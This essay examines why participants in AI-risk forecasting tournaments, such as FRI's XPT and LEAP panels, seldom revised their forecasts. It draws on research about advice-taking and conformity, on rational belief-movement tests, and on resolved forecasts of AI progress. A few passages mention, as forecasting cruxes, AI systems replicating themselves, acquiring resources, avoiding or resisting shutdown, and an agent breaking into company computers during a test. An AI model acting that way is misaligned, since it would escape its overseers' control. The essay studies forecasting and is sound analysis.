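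The 2023 project partly answers these complaints. It dropped the other subjects, and the median skeptic spent 80 hours on AI alone. If lack of time had been the main obstacle in the XPT, we would expect the skeptics to have moved noticeably, and they did not. But the 2023 project recruited people for their opposed views, which excluded most of those who might have been persuadable. Neither project tested what would happen if uncertain people discussed a single subject for 80 hours, because the XPT gave its undecided participants too little time and the 2023 project probably had few of them. FRI wonders whether fewer participants who worked well together, or more time in person, would have produced better results.

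More discussion also might not have brought the sides together, because people can think less of someone after hearing their reasons. Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, describes this in Astral Codex Ten. He felt tempted to defer to the forecasters when he thought of them as anonymous experts, but he found their actual arguments hard to take seriously. He lowered his estimate to 20 to 25%, which he presented, half in jest, as the lowest his intuition would accept. That took him between a quarter and two fifths of the way to the tournament's medians, about as far as people move in advice experiments and much further than most of the panellists moved.

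His reaction could be confirmation bias, or he could be a competent reader who noticed that some of the arguments were bad. Yaniv's theory predicts that people give advice more weight when they can see the reasons for it, but this should hold only if they think the reasons are good. The skeptics in the 2023 project doubted long theoretical arguments in general, so reading more was unlikely to persuade them.

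### Is this much stasis unusual?

If intelligent people who disagree rarely persuade each other on any subject, the lack of movement on the AI-risk panels may not be peculiar to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, gives some evidence from other fields. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 scholars who had worked on 13 of those projects replied. About a third of the 29 reported some change of belief. One of the 29 said that people don't change their minds much but "open them a little wider".

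That looks like more movement than FRI saw, but the difference may be smaller than it appears. Everyone who replied had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one, so the survey missed those who quarrelled and gave up. The scholars were also judging themselves. When they reported a change, they said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved toward them. Five complained that their opponent had not moved enough, and nobody said the results favoured the other side. At least some of them must have been wrong about the results, unless everyone whose side lost declined to answer.

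Those collaborators had also designed a study together, collected new data and looked at the result, which the AI-risk panels had not. One scholar found that a choice in their own analysis had helped cause the contradiction between the two teams. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted a complete change. If people move only this much after an experiment designed to settle the matter, they would probably move less after an argument about the year 2100.

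People do change their minds about AI risk in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

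The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (61%) stayed in the same range, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. How far people moved depended on how much they said they had known about the arguments beforehand.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
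| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The bottom row describes ten people, two of whom moved, so the apparent reversal among experts could easily be chance. The decline down the rest of the table is firmer, and it isn't explained by better-informed people starting with higher estimates, since all the groups began at similar levels. It fits Yaniv's finding that knowledgeable people give less weight to advice. But the table doesn't show whether the experts were closed-minded or had already taken the arguments into account, perhaps years earlier. Someone who has already adjusted for an argument shouldn't adjust again when they hear it repeated.

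It also doesn't show that the newcomers improved. They heard mainly one side, from a skilled advocate, in an audience that had chosen to attend. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers measuring the talk's effect. The newcomers' confidence also rose more than anyone else's, but Lorenz's students in Zurich had become more confident without their crowd becoming significantly more accurate.

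Newcomers in the Harvard audience moved after an hour, while the XPT's superforecasters hardly moved in four months. Being well informed may explain why the concerned experts didn't move, since they knew the arguments before they arrived. It explains the superforecasters less well if Alexander was right that many participants had barely encountered the arguments. But the audience had come to hear about the danger and already put it near 50%, while McCluskey's colleagues suspected hype from the beginning. The superforecasters may have been appropriately hard to persuade, or they may never have looked closely at the arguments.

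## What have later events shown about who should have moved?

Some of the XPT's questions have since resolved, so we can check a few of the forecasts that participants declined to revise. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its results for the first 38 questions to resolve. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about more than one date. The resolved questions concern bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. They show how well each group judged the next three years, but not whether AI will cause human extinction.

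### Would meeting halfway have helped?

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. FRI checked their forecasts of language models' scores on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It also checked their forecasts of when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI system did so in July 2025.

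The first four rows of the table show the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. The last two rows show each group's median forecasts for 2024. The "Halfway" column shows where both groups would have ended up if each had moved halfway to the other.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Halfway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | Happened |
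| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 16.1% | Happened |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | Happened |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

On the four AI outcomes, the superforecasters' average probability was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. Meeting halfway would have put both at about 17%, making the superforecasters more accurate and the experts less accurate. On the two climate questions, meeting halfway would have helped the experts instead. Their error on hydrogen would have shrunk from $4.00 to $3.50, while the superforecasters' would have grown from $3.00 to $3.50.

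Both groups were wrong in the same direction in every row, so averaging their forecasts cancels little of the error. On hydrogen, the groups' squared misses are 9 and 16, which average 12.5, and the squared miss of the halfway forecast is 12.25, or 2% lower. On the AI questions, the reduction is about 1%. The groups' disagreement did almost nothing to improve the combined forecast on these questions, but moving closer together would not have improved it either. FRI picked out these questions as surprises, so they probably make pooling look worse than it was across the whole set.

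Deferring to the domain experts would have improved the superforecasters' forecasts on AI but worsened them on green technology. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. AI then advanced faster than either group expected, and green technology advanced more slowly than either expected. This doesn't show that either group understood its subjects better, because a general habit of expecting a lot of change, or a little, would produce the same record. The skeptics of 2023 showed this kind of habit when they reasoned that the world usually changes slowly.

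The AI results favour the experts, but it is hard to say how strongly. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvements in AI probably contributed to all four. If we treat them as one event, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1, and the right figure is probably closer to that.

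Earlier accounts of the XPT described the groups as differing little on benchmark questions. Both descriptions could be correct, since the groups' middle forecasts could be close while the experts gave more probability to very high scores. Either way, being wrong about the speed of AI progress gives the superforecasters only a modest reason to change their minds about extinction, since their estimates of that risk stayed low even when they assumed human-level AI would arrive.

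### Did discussion make forecasts more accurate?

The most useful comparison would be between participants' accuracy before and after they talked to one another. FRI collected the forecasts needed for this comparison, because participants first answered alone, but its summary of the results does not include it.

Participants' forecasts of spending on the most expensive AI training run, which extended as far as 2050, offer a hint. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters went up a little. Arguments for low forecasts included that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that major companies were cutting costs.

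*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures with those of Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters' figures imply spending that starts at $35 million and grows by about 6 to 11% a year, and the experts' imply $60 million growing by about 6 to 20%. Epoch also started at $60 million but used growth of 34 to 91%. After eight years, spending would reach only about $80 million at the superforecasters' fastest rate and about $250 million at the experts' fastest rate. It would reach over $600 million at Epoch's slowest rate and more than $10 billion at its fastest.

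The low figures now look implausible. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Companies of that size are unlikely to spend so little on their most expensive models. If the low figures are wrong, the experts had the better forecast at the start and discussion made it worse. The safeguard argument is about this kind of harm, but the example covers only one question, and the experts may have been right to change their minds on others.

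### Can track records settle the long-run dispute?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far scores typically are from their average), and FRI could not distinguish it from chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

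However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Such a test favors people who expect little to happen. It is weaker evidence of who would notice a rare, dramatic change in time, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

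Pooling improved accuracy more than the choice of group did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. If the scores followed a bell curve, that would be like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. The participants' errors must therefore have differed enough to partly cancel, as the safeguard argument requires. But FRI found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The gain also does not show that refusing to move caused it, because people who had revised their forecasts for good reasons might have had an even more accurate median.

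FRI divided the participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither worried experts nor skeptical superforecasters can cite the most accurate short-range forecasters as evidence that the other side should have moved on extinction.

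This lack of correlation is weak evidence, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of AI risk was 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores came from skill and the rest from luck. We would then expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce a correlation of that size when the true one is zero. FRI could therefore have missed a real relationship in either direction.

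A clear correlation wouldn't have shown who should have moved either. People who forecast well three years ahead, on questions where a trend line does well, may have no special skill at forecasting 78 years ahead. The case for deferring to superforecasters is their short-range record, and for experts it is their knowledge. The XPT results give neither group a clear advantage overall, and they don't show that a good short-range record or expert knowledge makes forecasts for 2100 more accurate.

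The next group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. FRI plans to check whether people who do well at forecasting five to eight years ahead have different views on long-run risk.

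### What did the 2023 participants expect to change their minds?

The 2023 adversarial collaboration asked participants in advance which events would change their forecasts, so that they could later see who should revise them. Most of the questions about these events resolve in 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how useful a crux was to one person by its value of information, which is how much learning the answer would change that person's belief on average. They give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and who thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening before then. If the event happens, the participant's forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. These two forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 25%:

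0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A participant's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If it doesn't, they should change it before the answer is known. In one example, a skeptic starts at 1%. An event with a 20% chance would raise this to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't.

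Rosenberg and colleagues gauge the size of these effects by comparing them with an imaginary oracle who tells people whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For at least half of the participants in each group, they found a question at least 5 to 10% as informative as the oracle. The two examples above are about that informative when measured by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. On average, the answer would remove about 5% of the concerned participant's uncertainty and about 9% of the skeptic's.

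Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer to a question would change the gap between two people. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether AI systems could be dangerous. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

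There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers. Suppose a concerned participant and a skeptic both give an event a 20% chance. The concerned participant's AI-risk estimate would go from 25% to 29% if the event happened and to 24% if it didn't. The skeptic's would go from 1% to 4.2% or 0.2%. The gap between them, now 24 points, would become 24.8 or 23.8, which still averages 24 when weighted by the chance of each outcome. The expected gap can shrink only if the two disagree about how likely the event is, or if one's estimate would overtake the other's.

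The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question were likely to reduce a large disagreement by much, the two sides would already disagree less. A small expected change in the gap doesn't mean people would ignore the answer. The skeptic in the example above would more than quadruple their estimate if the event happened.

By the participants' own account, rapid benchmark progress since 2022 should not have changed their views on extinction much. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes. The skeptics' top cruxes were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. An event that changed one group's views might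 therefore not change the other's.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities were relevant to both groups. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of such capabilities would change their views, and the concerned group would be reassured if none had been found by 2030 despite years of progress. Evidence of danger can appear at any time before 2030, but full reassurance can come only then, so the skeptics could have reason to move earlier than the concerned group.

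If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a company's computers during a test, a skeptic would have some reason to worry more. But the break-in alone would not settle the forecasting question, which requires an evaluator to find that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. The most direct test of the 2023 participants would be to ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and compare any changes with those they had predicted for themselves.

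### Do forecasters move when events do?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show how forecasts change over time. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the first three surveys covered general AI progress, AI in scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, far less than participants in the 2023 project spent on their forecasts, but LEAP surveys them repeatedly, which neither earlier project did.

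Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for the first time repeated a question from the first survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters had hardly changed their forecasts in four months of debate. This suggests that events can change forecasts when arguments do not, as the skeptics had said in 2023 about their own forecasts.

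The comparison has limits. LEAP's panellists were forecasting AI's general impact, and someone can expect a large impact without expecting extinction. The panellists read arguments as well as news during those nine months. If both groups raise their forecasts together, the gap between them may stay the same.

Forecasters can also move too late or too little, and there is evidence that LEAP's panellists did. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with later events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow, which is the same order as in the XPT. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath,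 a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI systems had reached 40% a year earlier, and they reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had publicly argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some stake in the result. But he also reports his own misses. Experts outside the panel underestimated the pace of progress too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully validated the proof.

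The slow-change view did better on the economy. Todd says most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. AI can improve rapidly on tests of ability while society changes slowly, and a skeptic would say that extinction depends more on the pace of change in society.

Todd attributes his early errors to compromise. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the slower earlier one. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, and AI stayed on the faster trend. Compromising was a reasonable response to uncertainty and limited how wrong he could be, but it became a mistake once the evidence favoured one trend. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

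According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, in 2025 the specialists Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts of when AGI will arrive to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. The chart rounds the dates of forecasts and estimates some of the ranges. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from a group that revises its forecasts regularly, moved its dates only slightly earlier but reported more confidence because its evidence and model had improved. Revisions in both directions are some evidence that forecasters are responding to events and not just drifting with opinion. LEAP has so far repeated only one question, during a period of fast progress, so it can't yet show whether its panellists would lower their forecasts if progress slowed.

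## How can learning be told from conformity, and conviction from bias?

Forecasters who raise their estimates after nine months of AI news may have learned from the news, or they may have followed other forecasters. Those who don't change their estimates may have good reasons, or they may be ignoring evidence they dislike. An observer can't tell which from the forecasts alone and needs to know more about the forecasters.

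### Two kinds of influence

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which a person takes others' beliefs as evidence, from normative influence, in which a person tries to meet expectations. The expectations can be other people's or the person's own, and a person who fails to meet their own feels guilt or anxiety. The two influences usually act together, but a person can say something they disbelieve to please a group, or accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent.

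Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 psychology students at New York University with a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Each student had to pick which of three lines matched a fourth. This is easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials three other supposed participants all gave the same wrong answer. In some versions these were accomplices in the room. In others the students sat behind partitions and saw only lights, which they believed showed other students' answers but which the experimenters controlled. The table gives the average number of times a student gave the same wrong answer as the others.

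| Version | Errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face, answering aloud | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions, answering by button | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Behind partitions, after writing a private answer and then erasing it | 3.90 |
| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on a signed sheet to hand in | 1.38 |
| Face to face, after writing an answer on a signed sheet to hand in | 2.52 |

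Hiding the students from one another reduced their errors only a little, whereas Asch's students made less than one error on average when they judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that much of the remaining influence was informational, since people reasonably treat three agreeing witnesses as evidence. But some students did not realise that their answers were anonymous, so the experiment probably understated how much of the influence was normative.

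The prize more than doubled the errors, even though it rewarded accuracy and students lost points for their group by following the others. Seven of the 15 students who could win it mentioned an obligation to their group, but none of the 13 comparable students without a prize did. So paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent conformity if they also feel part of a team, and the XPT put its participants into teams.

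In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who first wrote down their answers were much harder to sway. Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects also began by recording forecasts, which is usually a good way to keep opinions independent. But the students' first answers were nearly always correct, and a forecaster would presumably feel just as tied to a bad first forecast. Deutsch and Gerard classed that tie as normative influence too, so some of the lack of change on the AI-risk panels could have been conformity to the forecasters' own earlier forecasts.

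Students followed the others slightly more often when they judged the lines from memory, which made them less certain. This suggests that forecasts about 2100 would be easy to sway. However, Deutsch and Gerard also expected, without data, that people would not treat others' judgments as good evidence if they thought the others were equally unsure. Many of the 2023 participants, in both camps, said that nobody can forecast so far ahead with confidence, which may be one reason they gave so little weight to their opponents' forecasts.

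### What moved the 2023 participants?

Each camp in the 2023 project expected to be influenced mainly by its own side. The median skeptic gave a 5% chance that the XPT's superforecasters, if asked again in 2030, would have a median forecast of extinction from AI of at least 5%. If that happened, the skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's forecast would not change.

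Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this influence is informational rather than normative, but they left testing this to future work. The numbers slightly support their view. A skeptic who only wanted to match the superforecasters would move to about 5%, and a concerned participant who only wanted to keep up with the alignment researchers would stop at about 12%. But participants spent no more than ten minutes on each of these questions, and people may not respond to their friends' changes of mind as they expect to.

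Loyalty to their own camp could also have kept people from changing their minds. If it had, each camp's forecasts would probably have moved closer together over the eight weeks. The concerned group still disagreed widely, with forecasts running from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end. The skeptics' highest forecast fell from 3% to 2%. Ranges are a crude measure, but these show little sign of convergence within a camp.

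The participants' own explanations are more direct evidence. None of the concerned participants raised their forecasts, and six lowered them. Three did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. One of these went from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20%, and the third, who had come to think that the EU and the US would probably regulate AI usefully, from 21% to 18%. Of the other three, one had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI "takeover" that people survive, and one gave no reason.

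If these accounts are right, at least three people learned from the news rather than from their opponents. The participant who halved their forecast gave as one reason a public statement by most of the field's leading figures. That statement was other people's opinion, but it was also good evidence of how seriously governments would take the problem, which affects the risk. Still, people often misjudge why they changed their minds, and it is more comfortable to credit events than to admit that the other side was right.

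Almost every skeptic's forecast changed. Five raised theirs, moving toward the concerned camp, four lowered theirs, and one more corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. If they had been giving way to their opponents, for good reasons or bad, they would not have split so evenly.

### How far should a coherent forecaster expect to move?

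Before calling unchanged forecasts biased, we need to know how much change to expect from someone who reasons well. The averaging rule for cruxes also applies over time, so a coherent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this rule to work out how much a forecast should move in total. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Over any period, a coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

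To see why, call today's forecast p and tomorrow's q. Tomorrow's movement minus tomorrow's fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero for every day. Its sum over any number of days therefore also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast falls to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

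A concerned forecaster who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 25% should expect a total movement of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 by the time the question is settled, and less before then. A skeptic at 0.1% should expect 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, about 1/188 as much.

The same rule limits the chance each forecaster can give to a large change in their own forecast. The skeptic, at 0.1%, can give at most a 0.5% chance to someday holding a forecast of 20%, because 0.5% of 20% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly point out that the skeptics could not, without contradicting their own forecasts, see more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. The concerned forecaster can see up to about a 75% chance of someday falling to 0.12%, the skeptics' final median, as long as the forecast goes to 100% in the remaining cases.

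An unchanged forecast is weaker evidence of bias when it started near zero. A coherent skeptic at 0.1% would nearly always still be there eight weeks later. Such a skeptic might give a 1% chance to an alarming discovery that would raise their forecast to 1%. If no such discovery was made, the forecast would fall only to about 0.09%. A concerned forecaster has more room to move, and one who stayed at exactly 25% through years of important news would need to explain why none of it mattered.

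Eight weeks is a short time for either of them. If uncertainty about the century fell at an even pace until 2100, the concerned forecaster's expected movement over two months would be about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical change of two percentage points. The median concerned participant moved five points. For the participant who went from 60% to 30%, the change amounted to more than a third of the movement that a coherent forecaster at 60% should expect before the question is settled (0.09 out of 0.24). That could have been a fair response to surprising news or an overreaction to it.

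A concerned forecaster's estimate can also barely change for decades without the forecaster being biased. If they thought a catastrophe would come without warning and was equally likely in any year, their forecast should fall by about a third of a percentage point a year while nothing happened. The total movement in such a quiet century would be less than 0.001. Nearly all of the expected movement of 0.1875 comes from the quarter of futures in which the catastrophe happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. How suspicious a nearly unchanged forecast is therefore depends on whether the forecaster expected warning signs.

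These results hold only if the question has a yes-or-no answer with a fixed meaning, and the forecaster reports what they believe and revises it only by weighing new information correctly. The averages cover all the futures the forecaster considers possible, while we see only one. To test the forecaster, an outside observer must also assume that the starting forecast was right given what the forecaster knew, which is what the two camps disagree about. If the right figure in 2023 was 10%, a skeptic at 0.1% would probably meet strong contrary evidence far more often than they expected. Their calm in the meantime would be consistent with their beliefs but would not make those beliefs accurate.

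Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of evidence still passes their test, because that person's forecasts look like those of someone who never received it. This is a serious limitation here, since critics accuse the panellists of ignoring evidence. A single forecaster can fail the test by revising too much, but not by revising too little. Some coherent forecasters barely revise their forecasts, so one person's unchanged forecast cannot prove bias.

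Larger samples would help, but not on the main question. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. If every forecast ran until its question was settled, reaching that total would take about 16 forecasts starting at 25% or about 3,000 starting at 0.1%. The forecasts would also need to concern separate events, but whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is a single event.

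The test does work on shorter questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' falling uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others. Organisers of an AI-risk panel could therefore compare each member's movement on AI with their movement on ordinary questions. If someone revises freely about elections but never about AI, it would be worth asking them why.

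Excess movement in a forecasting tournament seems to conflict with the experiments in which people give too little weight to advice. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may explain part of the difference. It reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Forecasters would then move too much in response to a steady stream of minor political news and too little in response to one very good argument. If people treat arguments about AI the same way, a panel that hardly moves has either underreacted to strong arguments or avoided the usual overreaction to weak ones.

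### Testing people who moved

Organisers can find out more by randomly showing some panellists only the reasons for other people's forecasts and others only the numbers. Panellists who revise their forecasts after reading reasons alone have responded to arguments, because they have no number to copy. Rowe and Wright ran a comparison of this kind in 1996 and found that reasons produced better revisions. Revisions made after seeing numbers alone are harder to interpret, since a stranger's number is evidence too, and people who follow false medians may do so because they trust them. The AI-risk panellists saw reasons and numbers together, so their few revisions can't be sorted this way.

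To separate deference to evidence from a wish to fit in, organisers could collect two revised forecasts from each person, one that the panel sees and one that only the organisers see. If only the public forecasts move toward the group, the wish to fit in is probably responsible. If both move equally, it probably isn't, although Deutsch and Gerard's students show that some people will not believe a promise of anonymity. Someone might also change their mind privately but keep their public forecast because they had defended it for weeks.

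Asking forecasters again a few months after the debate can also help. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private and lasting changes of belief, so opinions that have drifted back by then were probably never sincere. News in the meantime could also change opinions, so the organisers would need to ask a comparison group that had not taken part.

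But a change of mind can last without being an improvement. In Muzafer Sherif's experiments, people in a dark room estimated how far a stationary point of light had moved. Those who had converged on a group's estimate kept giving it when Sherif later tested them alone, according to the encyclopedia article *Social Influence*. They seem to have sincerely accepted a false estimate.

Bolger and colleagues list the balance of opposing opinions among the factors that may make people change their minds, so organisers could also vary the size of the majority. They could show everyone the same reasons but tell some that three panellists held the opposing view and others that eight did. If people move further when the number is larger, they are responding to the headcount. That can be sensible if the eight reached their view separately, so the extra movement suggests conformity mainly when it appears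 in public forecasts and not in private ones. Deutsch and Gerard mention that three accomplices swayed Asch's subjects about as much as eight did, so increasing the majority beyond three may have little further effect.

The 2023 project had no majority because its camps were equal in size. Individual XPT teams may have had one, since many experts dropped out, which probably left teams with different mixes of members. FRI could check whether participants moved toward the larger side in their own team.

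The most useful evidence is whether revisions brought forecasts closer to what later happened, but this needs a fair comparison, because moving toward a group usually makes an individual more accurate even if the person has learned nothing. Suppose someone gives two events a 10% chance each, the group gives both 30%, and only the first event happens. The person's squared errors add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they drift halfway to the group, to 20% on each event, the total falls to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the group's arguments instead persuade them only about the first event, and they move to 30% on that one, the total falls to 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50.

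Both people moved 20 points in total and both improved, but only the one who moved selectively learned which event was more likely. Organisers should therefore compare people's revisions with a mechanical shift of the same total size toward the group. The selective mover could be lucky on a couple of questions, so the comparison would need dozens of them, as the XPT has.

### Testing people who stayed

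Conviction is harder to tell from bias than learning is from conformity, because a forecaster who keeps the same view has made no change to examine. Forecasters can summarise the other side's case and treat its members courteously and still be biased. Most of the 2023 participants did say they were satisfied with the opposing group, though, so they probably didn't dismiss its arguments out of hostility.

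A panellist who has good reasons for keeping their forecast should be able to say in advance what would change it, and by how much in each direction. By the averaging rule, the two directions have to balance, so someone who would become more worried after bad news but no less worried after good news is reasoning badly, as is someone whose forecast could only fall. FRI asked participants only for the forecast they would make if each event happened, and used the rule to calculate the forecast they would make if it didn't. This was a sensible way to save their time, but it meant that nobody could fail the test. Asking for both forecasts would take a few more minutes.

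These early commitments also protect people from unfair accusations. Some of the concerned participants expected to lower their risk estimates if evaluators found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, because governments would react or because the finding would show that the evaluations worked. Someone who didn't know this might think they were making excuses when they lowered their estimates.

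Telling conviction from bias requires a detailed description of the event. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations about AI may affect how they interpret an answer. Told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic might imagine something harmless that satisfies the wording. Both would be using their existing beliefs to interpret a vague report, which is often reasonable. But if the skeptic had agreed beforehand that a specific event would count as serious evidence and then found reasons to discount it, that would look like bias.

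Organisers could also test for bias directly by hiding which camp an argument came from, or by telling half the panellists that an ally made it and the other half that an opponent did. Some difference in ratings would be reasonable, because a trustworthy source is evidence. But if panellists can check an argument's steps themselves, they should not rate it much lower when an opponent makes it.

No single sign in the table below is conclusive, and one person can fit different rows on different questions.

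| What the panellist did | Response to feedback | Private and later forecasts | Record on questions that resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved for good reasons | Moves after seeing reasons without numbers, and can name the fact or argument responsible | Private forecast moves as much as the public one, and the change lasts | Revisions beat an equal-sized shift toward the group |
| Moved to conform | Moves after seeing numbers without reasons, and further when the majority is larger | Public forecast moves more than the private one, and later drifts back | Revisions do no better than an equal-sized shift toward the group |
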